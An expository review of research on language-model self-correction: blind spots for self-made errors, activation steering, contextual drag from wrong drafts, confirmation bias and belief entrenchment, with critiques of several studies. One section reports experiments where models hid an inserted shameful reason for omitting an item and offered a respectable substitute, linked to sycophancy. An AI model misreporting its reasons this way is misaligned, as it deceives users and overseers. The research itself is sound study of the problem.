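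On the harder mathematics, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored about 49 per cent whether or not the error was in its own text. The blind spot is therefore a poor explanation for the heavy losses that Yang, Lee and colleagues found when they made models of this family begin their reasoning with an entire wrong solution.

### Errors that models make themselves

The average of 64.5 per cent comes from planted errors, and Tsui warns that it doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. To get closer to such an estimate, Tsui took wrong answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had given to mathematical and factual questions, and showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them.

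These models had corrected none of the errors when they first wrote them, so Tsui treats the result as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model knows enough to catch. Even this may be slightly too high, because a second attempt at a question sometimes succeeds by luck. The samples were also small, with 76 to 274 errors each, and one estimate was 5.3 per cent, plus or minus 5.1 points.

The rest of the errors are ambiguous, because the model may not have known better or may have failed to check the user's message properly. Llama-3.1-8B corrected about two thirds of the planted mistakes in the word problems when they came from the user, but at most about a tenth of its own mistakes when those were presented as the user's. Its own mistakes are concentrated on questions it finds hard, whereas the mistakes GPT-4.1 planted were often in problems Llama could solve. For small models at least,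 presenting a model's own errors as the user's does little to get them corrected.

### Few corrections in the training data

Tsui's first explanation for the blind spot is that ordinary training examples rarely show someone fixing a mistake. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, and synthetic examples reflect that preference. Tsui counted correction markers in eight public datasets used to fine-tune models (train them further on examples). In the five ordinary datasets, the median example had none and the 95th percentile was one. The median was 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3, two datasets written by reasoning models.

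The counts are a rough measure because the list of markers includes everyday words such as "But" and "However". The s1K-1.1 dataset also fits the pattern badly, since it was made for training reasoning models but had a median count of zero.

Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence than the counts. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts, going through them twice and using LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights. Averaged over the three datasets, the blind spot fell from 0.896 to 0.216, a reduction of 76.0 per cent. On the word problems, accuracy was now 55.6 per cent with the error in the user's message and 36.3 per cent with it in the model's own answer, so the blind spot was

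$$1-\frac{0.363}{0.556}=0.347.$$

Most of this improvement is real, because the model's accuracy on errors in its own answers rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent. A small part comes from the model getting worse at correcting the user. If its accuracy there had stayed at 65.2 per cent, the blind spot would have been 0.443.

Over 98 per cent of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of checking rather than more mathematics. The corrections alone may not have taught it this habit, because the examples also differ from ordinary answers in length and style, and either difference could make a model less likely to stop after a wrong result.

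Qwen3 models, which can run the same weights with reasoning on or off, show that training on such material isn't sufficient. When the error was in its own answer, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5 per cent accuracy across the three datasets with reasoning off and 89.4 per cent with reasoning on. The model had the ability to correct the errors in both cases, but the format of the conversation determined whether it used that ability.

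### An internal direction for conversational role

The second proposed cause concerns what happens inside the model. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Tsui recorded these at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's answer and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between the two recordings defines a *conversational-role direction*:

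$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{own}}-h_i^{\text{user}}\right),$$

where $h_i$ is the activation for example $i$. Subtracting a multiple of $d$ while the model processes an error in its own answer makes its activations more like those for an error from the user. If the direction affects correction, accuracy should rise although the text is unchanged.

Tsui computed the direction from the word problems and applied it to all three datasets in two models. The table gives accuracy on errors in the model's own answer after subtracting three times the direction, with a random direction of equal size as a control:

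| Model and errors | Unchanged | Role direction | Random direction | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivial questions | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, word problems | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harder mathematics | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivial questions | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word problems | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
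| Qwen2.5-7B, harder mathematics | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

The shift raised accuracy in every row. The gain was clearly larger than the random direction's in every case except Qwen2.5-7B on the trivial questions, where there was little blind spot to remove. This is good evidence that the direction has a causal effect, but it is only part of the cause. On the word problems, the shift closed about 38 per cent of the gap for Llama and 18 per cent for Qwen. A stronger shift closed more than half of Qwen's gap, but Llama did worse on the trivial questions with it than with a moderate shift. Adding the word "Wait" after an error also makes corrections more likely, yet it barely moves the activations along this direction, so at least one other mechanism must produce corrections.

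With the strongest shift along the direction, Llama sometimes wrote the header that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if its own answer were a message from the user. The direction may therefore represent that it's time to reply, rather than that someone else made the mistake. Tsui tested it only in these two models, neither of which is a reasoning model.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

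Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to derive the blind spot from the way a disturbance travels through a model. They write $h_t$ for the model's internal state at step $t$ and treat an error as a small change to an early state. The matrix $J_t=\partial h_t/\partial h_{t-1}$ describes how a small change in one state alters the next, and the product

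$$F_T=J_T J_{T-1}\cdots J_1$$

describes its effect after $T$ steps. The *spectral radius* $\rho$ of this matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions. In one dimension the idea is simple. A disturbance that shrinks by a tenth at each step is down to 12 per cent of its size after 20 steps, while one that grows by a tenth is almost seven times as large.

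Their main theorem states that a model has the blind spot if and only if $\rho\ge 1$. It assumes that the matrices $J_t$ are bounded, that each state is the previous one plus a smooth update, and that the largest eigenvalue is not repeated. The proof also relies on a less technical assumption, that a model can't detect an error whose effect persists but can detect and revise one whose effect fades. This assumption is doubtful, because a model needs to retain some trace of an error to correct it, and a fading effect could equally mean that the model bypassed the error.

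A more basic problem is that the proof treats the user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state. In Tsui's experiment, both are fixed text supplied by the experimenter, and only the role marker differs. The matrices also hold the earlier tokens constant, although a wrong number affects later text largely because it stays in the model's input.

A second theorem gives the strength that a marker such as "Wait" needs to trigger correction. Petrova and Vejsiu measure this strength, $\kappa$, by how much the marker changes the model's state, and state that correction occurs if and only if

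$$\kappa>\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

But in their proof they derive the opposite inequality, with $\kappa$ below the threshold, and reverse it without a valid argument. They then explain the success of "Wait" using $\rho=0.95$, a value at which, by their first theorem, there is no blind spot to remove.

The paper's experiments don't make up for these gaps. The main results table supposedly averages four models, but it lists a blind spot of 64.5 per cent without any intervention, which is exactly Tsui's figure for 14 models. The paper's separate measurements for the four models are 64.2, 61.5, 9.8 and 7.4 per cent, which average about 36. The paper offers a hypothesis about how errors spread, but not a sound derivation of the blind spot.

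### Do models say that inserted reasoning changed their answer?

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a method called Thought Injection to test whether models, when asked, report the influence of text in their own turn. They used 50 requests for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, for which the models almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein. They then began the reasoning block with an inserted decision to leave that item out. An *extreme* hint gave hatred of humans as the reason, while a *plausible* one gave a milder reason, such as pseudo-scientific groups misusing Einstein's name.

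Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Another language model judged the replies.

| Model | Item included, no hint | Included, extreme hint | Included, plausible hint | Disclosed, extreme hint | Disclosed, plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
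| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The hints usually changed the list, but the models disclosed an extreme hint in only 8 per cent of cases on average. They tended to give other reasons, such as a diversity of fields. Softening the hint's tone or replacing hatred with a wish to deceive people made little difference. The models repeated a respectable reason much more often than a shameful one, so low disclosure doesn't mean they had no access to the hint.

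The exact disclosure rates are uncertain because Hao and colleagues say they asked the question only when the item was missing, but they count a reply for every run with a hint. If they also asked about lists that still contained the item, DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate among the changed lists could have been as high as 7 per cent for extreme hints and 63 per cent for plausible ones. The main finding about extreme hints would still hold, but the one about plausible hints might not.

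In a control, the inserted reason was an obvious fact, for example that Newton lived long before the 20th century. All three models gave that reason in over 95 per cent of replies. This shows that the judge can recognise a stated reason, but a model could work out from the question why Newton is missing, without using its earlier reasoning.

In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, the researchers tested the same extreme hint to avoid Abraham Lincoln in the user's message and in the reasoning block. When the hint was in the user's message, the model attributed the exclusion to the user, even though the hint called it the model's own decision. When it was in the reasoning block, the model wrote that "I" should avoid Lincoln. As in Tsui's experiments, the position of the text influenced how the model treated it. The system prompt also told the model that users couldn't see its reasoning without permission,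 which may have discouraged disclosure.

Finally, the researchers looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that corresponds to sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. Just before the model replied, its activations pointed towards sycophancy on average when it went on to hide an extreme hint (+0.250) and away from it when it went on to disclose one (−0.291). The model may therefore have been inclined towards an agreeable explanation before it started its reply. However, it disclosed the hint in only 1.0 per cent of 5,000 runs, so the comparison includes only about 50 disclosing replies. A link with sycophancy also doesn't show that the model knew the real reason and chose to conceal it.

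## Does rejecting an error end its influence?

A model may correctly label a solution as wrong and still repeat parts of it. In *Contextual Drag*, researchers at Princeton asked reasoning models to check a wrong solution before solving the problem themselves. Most of the open-weight models did much worse than when they saw no wrong solution, and some did worse even when they had rejected it.

### Solving a problem after seeing a wrong draft

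The researchers put one or two wrong solutions, called drafts, in the prompt. The model had to check each draft until it found a fatal mistake, label the draft correct or incorrect, and then write a correct solution, in which it could reuse sound ideas. The drafts were the visible solutions, without chains of thought, of the three open-weight models that did best on each task. The researchers kept problems that these models solved only some of the time, and ran every tested model 16 times on each problem.

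The eight tasks were four sets of competition mathematics, GPQA, MMLU-Redux (a cleaned-up version of MMLU), a test of reasoning about short programs called CRUXEval-I, and an arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24. This table pools the 60 competition problems and adds GPQA:

| Model | Maths, no draft | One wrong draft | Two | GPQA, no draft | One wrong draft | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
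| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 93% | 94% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 95% | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60% | 47% | 45% | 58% | 36% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51% | 18% | 21% | 47% | 17% | 13% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 76% | 61% | 58% | 67% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 61% | 49% | 47% | 52% | 35% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 36% | 37% | 58% | 34% | 23% |
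| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 27% | 24% | 48% | 27% | 20% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10% | 7% | 8% | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 8% | 8% | 21% | 15% | 15% |

The closed models, which the researchers tested only on mathematics because of the cost, lost 2 to 3 points. Half of the published scores for the two Gemini models are identical to two decimal places. This may be a copying error, so GPT-5's result is safer to rely on.

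A second wrong draft made little difference in mathematics but lowered accuracy further on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 71 per cent with no draft to 41 per cent with one wrong draft and 22 per cent with two. In tests with up to four drafts, including some correct ones, the correct drafts usually raised accuracy a lot, but models could still struggle when most of the drafts were wrong.

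Another control moved the question to the start of the prompt and the draft to the middle, where text tends to affect the output less. This helped on some tasks, but gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on CRUXEval-I fell from 81 to 55 per cent.

### How similar is the new solution to the draft?

The researchers used the Game of 24 to measure whether models reuse the structure of a wrong draft. The player gets four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and must use each one once to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing.

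Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, and the draft is

$$(7-4)\times 8+8=32.$$

A model rejects it and writes

$$(8-4)\times 7-8=20.$$

The order of the numbers and the result have changed, but the plan is still to subtract one number from another, multiply the difference by a third number, then add or subtract the last. No arrangement of these four numbers gives 24 this way. A correct solution is $(7-8\div 8)\times 4=24$.

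The measurement has three steps:

1. Turn each solution into a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever branches join.
2. Count the fewest changes that turn one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels a single number or operation. This count is the *tree edit distance*.
3. Compare the average distance between the draft and solutions written after seeing it with the average distance between the draft and solutions written without it.

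In the example, three relabellings turn the draft into the new attempt, while the correct solution is six changes away. In the experiment, solutions were closer to the draft when the model had seen it, even when the researchers removed the sentence that allowed models to reuse sound ideas.

A small distance doesn't mean the new solution is wrong, because a nearly correct draft can be a good starting point. The researchers measured structure only in this puzzle, so it is unclear whether the models' wrong answers in competition mathematics repeated the drafts' mistakes.

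### Does checking or a warning help?

To see whether checking protects a model, the researchers removed the instruction to check the draft. In another version, they kept the instruction but repeatedly told the model that the draft was incorrect and that it must not copy the answer. These are the results for the 60 competition problems with one wrong draft:

| Model | No draft | Draft, told to check | Draft, not told to check | Draft labelled incorrect |
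|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 60% | 47% | 52% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51% | 18% | 40% | 20% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 61% | 62% | 71% |
| Nemotron-7B | 61% | 49% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 36% | 37% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 27% | 28% | 33% |

The instruction to check the draft hurt gpt-oss-20b more than the draft itself did. The model lost 33 points with the instruction and 11 without it, so its very low scores are a poor measure of how strongly a wrong draft affects it. The instruction made little difference to the Nemotron and Qwen3 models in mathematics but raised their accuracy on GPQA by 8 to 12 points. Checking therefore partly protects some models, but none of these models matched its no-draft accuracy on either task.

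Labelling the draft as incorrect recovered about half of the loss in mathematics for the Nemotron and Qwen3 models. It had almost no effect on gpt-oss-20b and made gpt-oss-120b considerably worse.

On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. The researchers note that this benchmark depends more on knowledge than on reasoning, but there is a simpler possible explanation. The label rules out one of the answer options. Suppose a model gets 67 per cent of questions right and half of its wrong answers match the draft's. If it drops that option and otherwise keeps its preferences, its accuracy rises to

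$$\frac{67}{100-16.5}\approx 80\text{ per cent}.$$

Nemotron-32B did rise from 67 to 80 per cent on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA, which is also multiple-choice, it scored 65 per cent with the labelled draft and 67 per cent without one. A model that made good use of the label should have scored higher with the draft than without it, so the apparent near-full recovery on GPQA still falls short.

### After the model has rejected the draft

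A label in the prompt may have less effect than a judgement the model reaches itself. The researchers therefore looked separately at runs in which the model itself had labelled the wrong draft "Incorrect". In these runs, the Nemotron models did better on all four mathematics sets than they had without a draft, but gpt-oss-20b was 9 to 24 points below its no-draft accuracy. On GPQA, its accuracy fell from 45 per cent without a draft to 25 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 55 to 43.

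The researchers acknowledge that selecting these runs favours the models. A model that can already solve a problem is more likely to identify a wrong draft, so the Nemotron gains don't show that wrong drafts are useful. The losses are stronger evidence because they appeared despite this selection.

A rough calculation separates failing to reject a draft from failing after rejecting it. Let $d$ be the share of runs that reject the draft and $A_r$ the accuracy in those runs. If every run that accepts a wrong draft ends in a wrong answer, overall accuracy is

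$$A=d\,A_r.$$

In the Game of 24, gpt-oss-20b scored 42 per cent overall with a draft and 79 per cent after rejecting it, which means it rejected about 53 per cent of drafts. Its accuracy without a draft was also about 79 per cent, so almost all of the loss came from failing to reject drafts. On the 2024 AIME problems, it scored 52 per cent without a draft, 17.5 per cent overall with one, and 28.5 per cent after rejecting it. Even if it had rejected every draft, it would still have lost about 23 points.

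In the Game of 24, new solutions generally stayed closer to the draft even after the model had rejected it. Some of this influence was harmless, since gpt-oss-20b's accuracy had recovered by then. The evidence for harmful influence after rejection comes from the mathematics and science results, and it varies a lot between models.

Detecting an error and recovering from it are therefore separate abilities, as Yang and colleagues also concluded from their tests with irrelevant thoughts. When a model writes "that is wrong", it has judged the error correctly, but this is weak evidence that the rest of its reasoning no longer depends on the error.

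The same pattern can occur when the mistake is the model's own. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined 293 failed attempts by three recent models at interactive visual puzzles. The reasoning included doubts about the wrong belief in 89.4 per cent of the attempts, but the model abandoned that belief in only 7.5 per cent. In 58 attempts the model worked out the correct solution, and in 36 of those it went back to its original belief. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often doubt leads to success.

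### Repeatedly revising an answer

If wrong drafts lower accuracy, a model that keeps revising its own work could get worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found this decline in models without reasoning training. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K had fallen from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent, and Llama-2's from 62.0 to 36.5 per cent.

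Earlier studies had reported gains from revision, but some of them used the correct answer to decide when to stop, which prevented the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues used this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent. When they didn't use the correct answer, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. They concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning.

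Newer models do better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found that a second pass raised average performance on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision changed at most 2.1 per cent of answers from right to wrong on these puzzles, compared with up to 13.25 per cent on harder general questions. The study didn't compare revision with independent attempts that used the same amount of computation, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from finding errors.

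Reasoning models also check their work before they give a first answer, which leaves less for a later review to fix. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from failures in their reasoning two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks requiring step-by-step computation. Even so, the recovery rate on one set of visual puzzles was 23 per cent.

Reasoning training hasn't removed the risk from repeated revision. When gpt-oss-20b revised its own attempts over and over in *Contextual Drag*, its accuracy gradually declined, while a majority vote over independent attempts improved. The limit $b/(a+b)$ from the two-state illustration predicts this decline. In the 60 competition problems, the model ended with a right answer in 73.8 per cent of runs with a right draft and 17.7 per cent of runs with a wrong one. If those rates stayed constant from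 round to round, its accuracy would approach

$$\frac{0.177}{0.262+0.177}\approx 40\text{ per cent},$$

which is below the 51 per cent it achieves with no draft. The researchers ran this test only on gpt-oss-20b, which had some of the largest losses, so other reasoning models may not decline.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* provides a counterexample. It had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong totals in the conversation. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one. They avoided the errors because their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier totals. The models in *Contextual Drag* couldn't do this because they were told to go through the draft step by step.

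Wrong answers also affect recent closed models that aren't asked to check them. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers in conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without marking them as wrong. Performance fell by 38 per cent on spatial mathematics and 40 per cent on coding. These losses are much larger than GPT-5's in *Contextual Drag*, but the tasks and models differ too much to tell whether checking explains the difference.

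### Removing the error or training the model to start again

*Contextual Drag* tested two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model used it. In the first, the model rewrote the draft. In the second, called filtering here, the model planned a strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that fitted the plan. Filtering worked better overall. On GPQA, it raised Nemotron-32B from 49 to 68 per cent, about the same as with no draft, and gpt-oss-20b from 17 to 44 per cent, slightly below its no-draft score. Filtering takes three passes, while deleting the draft and solving the problem afresh takes one, so filtering is worthwhile only if drafts often contain something useful.

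The researchers also trained gpt-oss-20b to start again. In half of the 80,000 training examples, the model rejected a wrong draft and then solved the problem without referring to it. In the other half, it approved a correct draft and reused the answer. Accuracy on the competition problems with a wrong draft rose from 18 to 26 per cent. However, the original model had reached 40 per cent when they left out the instruction to check the draft.

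The training also lowered accuracy from 74 to 48 per cent when the draft was correct. By these figures, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about three quarters of the drafts were wrong. The trained model did worse with a correct draft than the original model did without a draft, so the training may have harmed its general problem-solving as well as its use of drafts.

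## Does reasoning correct a model's own first leaning?

A model can also start from an error that nobody planted. Before it writes any reasoning, it already favours some answer, and this *first leaning* is often wrong. Reasoning corrects many wrong leanings, but on one set of puzzles more than half of them remained afterwards. Showing that the leaning caused the final error is harder, because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question will tend to get it wrong both before and after reasoning.

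### How a leaning could affect the reasoning

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separate two ways in which a leaning could matter. If $Q$ is the question, $R$ the reasoning and $A$ the answer, then

$$P(A,R\mid Q)=P(A\mid Q,R)\,P(R\mid Q).$$

A model's first leaning could affect the reasoning it writes, $P(R\mid Q)$, for example if the model mentions only facts that support the favoured answer. The leaning could also affect the answer the model draws from that reasoning, $P(A\mid Q,R)$, so that the model gives the favoured answer even when the reasoning supports a different one.

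Wan and colleagues tested three small models without reasoning training on multiple-choice questions. They measured the leaning by the probability that a model gave each option when it answered directly. For the strength of the leaning, they used the entropy of these probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(A_i\mid Q)\log P(A_i\mid Q),$$

where $n$ is the number of options. With five options, $H$ is 1 if all are equally likely and about 0.14 if one has a probability of 96 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. A low value means a strong leaning.

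The table shows accuracy without and with reasoning:

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 71.1% → 69.0% | 70.5% → 74.2% | 62.3% → 76.6% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 65.1% → 65.3% | 56.4% → 63.1% | 54.2% → 64.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.4% → 79.6% | 72.1% → 75.7% | 66.6% → 71.3% |
| StrategyQA (factual puzzles) | 59.4% → 62.9% | 64.2% → 66.8% | 57.2% → 60.7% |
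| StrategyQA with the facts supplied | 73.4% → 80.8% | 76.0% → 81.7% | 71.2% → 73.8% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 21.7% → 34.3% | 29.1% → 48.0% | 24.4% → 52.8% |

Reasoning helped every model most on algebra, but it slightly lowered Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA and PIQA. The researchers rank the datasets by how much room they leave for confirmation bias, with everyday knowledge at the top and algebra at the bottom. They say Mistral's gains strictly follow this ranking, but PIQA is out of place. For OLMo2-7B, the gains on the first five datasets are in the opposite order. The researchers attribute this to OLMo's weaker leanings, which is possible, but that explanation makes the ranking hard to disprove.

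The comparison within a single dataset is more convincing. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral's answers were more likely to stay right or stay wrong when its initial leaning was strong, and reasoning helped least when the model was confidently wrong. With a strong leaning, the model also wrote shorter reasoning that explained one answer and gave fewer reasons against the others. These correlations are between averages for groups of questions, so they look stronger than they would for single questions.

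To test the second effect, Wan and colleagues gave one model reasoning written by another, choosing questions where the reasoning clearly pointed to an answer that the model reading it did not favour. Models with the strongest leanings followed the reasoning in 38 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and those with the weakest in 57 to 83 per cent. A model's leaning can therefore outweigh the reasoning it is given. This isn't necessarily a fault, because that reasoning may have been wrong, and a model with good grounds for its own answer should be harder to persuade.

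### How often a wrong first answer survives

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked two models to answer questions directly and then to solve the same questions with full reasoning. They counted how often a wrong direct answer came back unchanged:

| Model | Dataset | Direct answers that were wrong | Same wrong answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 52.3% | 26.2% |
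| Qwen3-8B | MuSR (puzzles set in stories) | 42.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | DetectBench (hidden clues) | 43.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MMLU-Pro | 41.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MuSR | 37.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | DetectBench | 39.1% | 34.9% |

The last column is a share of the wrong direct answers, not of all questions. It leaves out cases where the model switched to a different wrong answer, so subtracting it from 100% overstates the share of errors that reasoning corrected.

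If the paper's accuracy figures come from the same runs, they give a rough estimate of how often reasoning corrected a wrong first answer. On the 350 MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3-8B got 167 right directly and 250 right with reasoning, so it corrected at least 83 of its 183 wrong answers. It changed 135 of them, so it corrected at most that many, or between 45 and 74 per cent. On the 200 MuSR questions, it got 116 right directly and only 120 with reasoning. By the same calculation, it corrected between 5 and 38 per cent of its 84 wrong answers.

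Part of the gap between the datasets may come from the number of options. MMLU-Pro has up to ten per question and MuSR only a few, so a model that guessed again would pick the same wrong answer more often in MuSR. But a rate near 60 per cent is well above what guessing would produce.

The larger model did no better at dropping its wrong answers. Its rate of dropping them was 6 points higher on MMLU-Pro and slightly lower on the other two datasets, but with 75 to 183 wrong answers in each group, these differences could be due to chance. The models also differ in more than size, since the 80B model is an Instruct version without a separate reasoning mode. It also makes fewer direct errors, and those that remain are probably on harder questions.

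Models don't always keep their earliest answer. Shen and Yao also compared Qwen3-8B's final answer with one taken partway through its reasoning, at a point where it was confident. When the two differed, they asked the model to choose between them without telling it which came later, and it chose the later one in more than 95 per cent of cases. The published percentages imply that only the earlier answer was right in 18 MuSR cases and 15 MMLU-Pro cases, and that the model chose it in just one of these 33 cases. When judging its own work, the model seems to favour the answer with more reasoning behind it, even if that reasoning has led it away from the right one.

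A model's first answer within its reasoning also differs from its first leaning, because it comes after some work on the problem. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the accuracy of first and final answers in eight reasoning models. It found that the first answer largely determines the final one, and that later reflection improves accuracy little. It also found that models take longer to reach a first answer on hard problems than on easy ones, and reflect less afterward.

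If a model's first candidate is usually right, a low rate of change doesn't show that its checks are poor. For example, if the first candidate is right on 95 of 100 easy problems, a perfect checker would change only five answers. The checks should be judged by how often the model changes a wrong first candidate.

A leaning may also make reasoning longer without changing the answer. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) elicits leanings by telling a model to answer a question directly, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". It argues that these leanings trigger overthinking, which is needlessly long reasoning.

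### Does belief move in a predictable direction?

A rational reasoner with strong evidence for an answer will usually keep it, so persistence alone isn't a sign of bias. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by testing whether the starting belief alone can be used to predict which way the belief will move.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening and is about to read a report. A favourable report would raise her belief to 80 per cent, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 30. If she expects a favourable report with a probability of 0.6, her expected change is

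$$0.6\times 0.2+0.4\times(-0.3)=0.$$

It has to be zero. If she expected the report to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. In general, if $b$ is the starting belief and $\Delta b$ the change, a rational reasoner satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b\mid b]=0.$$

A quantity is a *martingale* if its expected future value, given what is known now, equals its current value. Zhou and colleagues' verdict is a martingale whenever the model samples its own text. He and colleagues measure the belief expressed in that text, which may not be a martingale. They use a separate judge model to read the beginning and end of the reasoning and rate the belief expressed in each from 0 to 1.

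They then fit a straight line to the changes across many questions:

$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1 b+\varepsilon.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the *Martingale Score*. It should be zero for a rational reasoner, and a positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the researchers call *belief entrenchment*. Here is an invented example:

| Starting belief | Final belief | Change |
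|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is 0. The slope is the sum of the products of the deviations from these averages, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the starting beliefs:

$$\beta_1=\frac{0.03+0.005+0.005+0.03}{0.09+0.01+0.01+0.09}=\frac{0.07}{0.20}=0.35.$$

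A question that starts 0.1 higher therefore has a change that is 0.035 higher on average. The change in any single row could be a sensible response to an argument, so a bias would be visible only in the pattern across rows.

He and colleagues applied the test to forecasting questions, opinions posted on the forum r/ChangeMyView, and a conference's decisions to accept or reject papers. They found positive slopes across models, prompts and subjects. Forecasting and chain-of-thought reasoning were among the conditions more prone to them.

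Sound reasoning can also produce a positive slope. The expected change is zero under the reasoner's own probabilities, but the average change across real questions will be zero only if the starting beliefs are well calibrated. Suppose claims a model rates at 0.6 are true 80 per cent of the time, and claims it rates at 0.4 are true 20 per cent of the time. If the model then worked out the truth in every case, its beliefs would rise by 0.2 on average in the first group and fall by 0.2 in the second. The slope would be 2, far more "entrenched" than the example above, even though the reasoning was perfect. Writing style could have a similar effect, because people and models often start cautiously and end with a firm conclusion.

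He and colleagues have a good reply to at least the first of these objections. Where the right answer later became known, higher scores went with less accurate final beliefs. If the slope came mainly from models correcting their early caution, higher scores should go with more accurate ones. Random errors in the judge's readings can't easily explain the result either. If a reading of the starting belief is too high by chance, the measured change will be too low, which pushes the slope down rather than up.

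### What failed runs can show

Several studies start from wrong final answers and look back for the point where the reasoning went wrong. They report that errors persist at high rates, but their samples exclude runs that corrected an error and reached the right answer.

The two-state illustration shows how much this matters. Let $w$ be the share of runs that begin with a wrong leaning, and let $b$ and $a$ now be the chances that a whole chain of reasoning corrects a wrong leaning or spoils a right one. The share of final errors that began as wrong leanings is

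$$\frac{w(1-b)}{w(1-b)+(1-w)a}.$$

With $w=0.4$ and $a=0.02$, this share is 96 per cent if reasoning corrects a fifth of wrong leanings, and still 77 per cent if it corrects nine tenths. Most final errors can therefore come from wrong first leanings even when reasoning is very good at correcting them.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, examined 484 wrong final answers that four models gave to competition mathematics problems. They define a *thinking trap* as an early wrong commitment, such as an unjustified assumption, that later checks fail to revise. They classed 89 per cent of the errors as traps. The share ranged from 80 per cent for gpt-oss-120b to 93 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

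The labelling method probably raised this figure. A language model labelled the runs, and its prompt included the right answer and an instruction to find exactly one trap, though it could report none. Almost any wrong solution contains an earliest serious mistake, so a model looking for one will usually find it. Two people checked 100 labels and agreed with 93 per cent, which shows that the labels fit the definition but not that the commitment prevented recovery.

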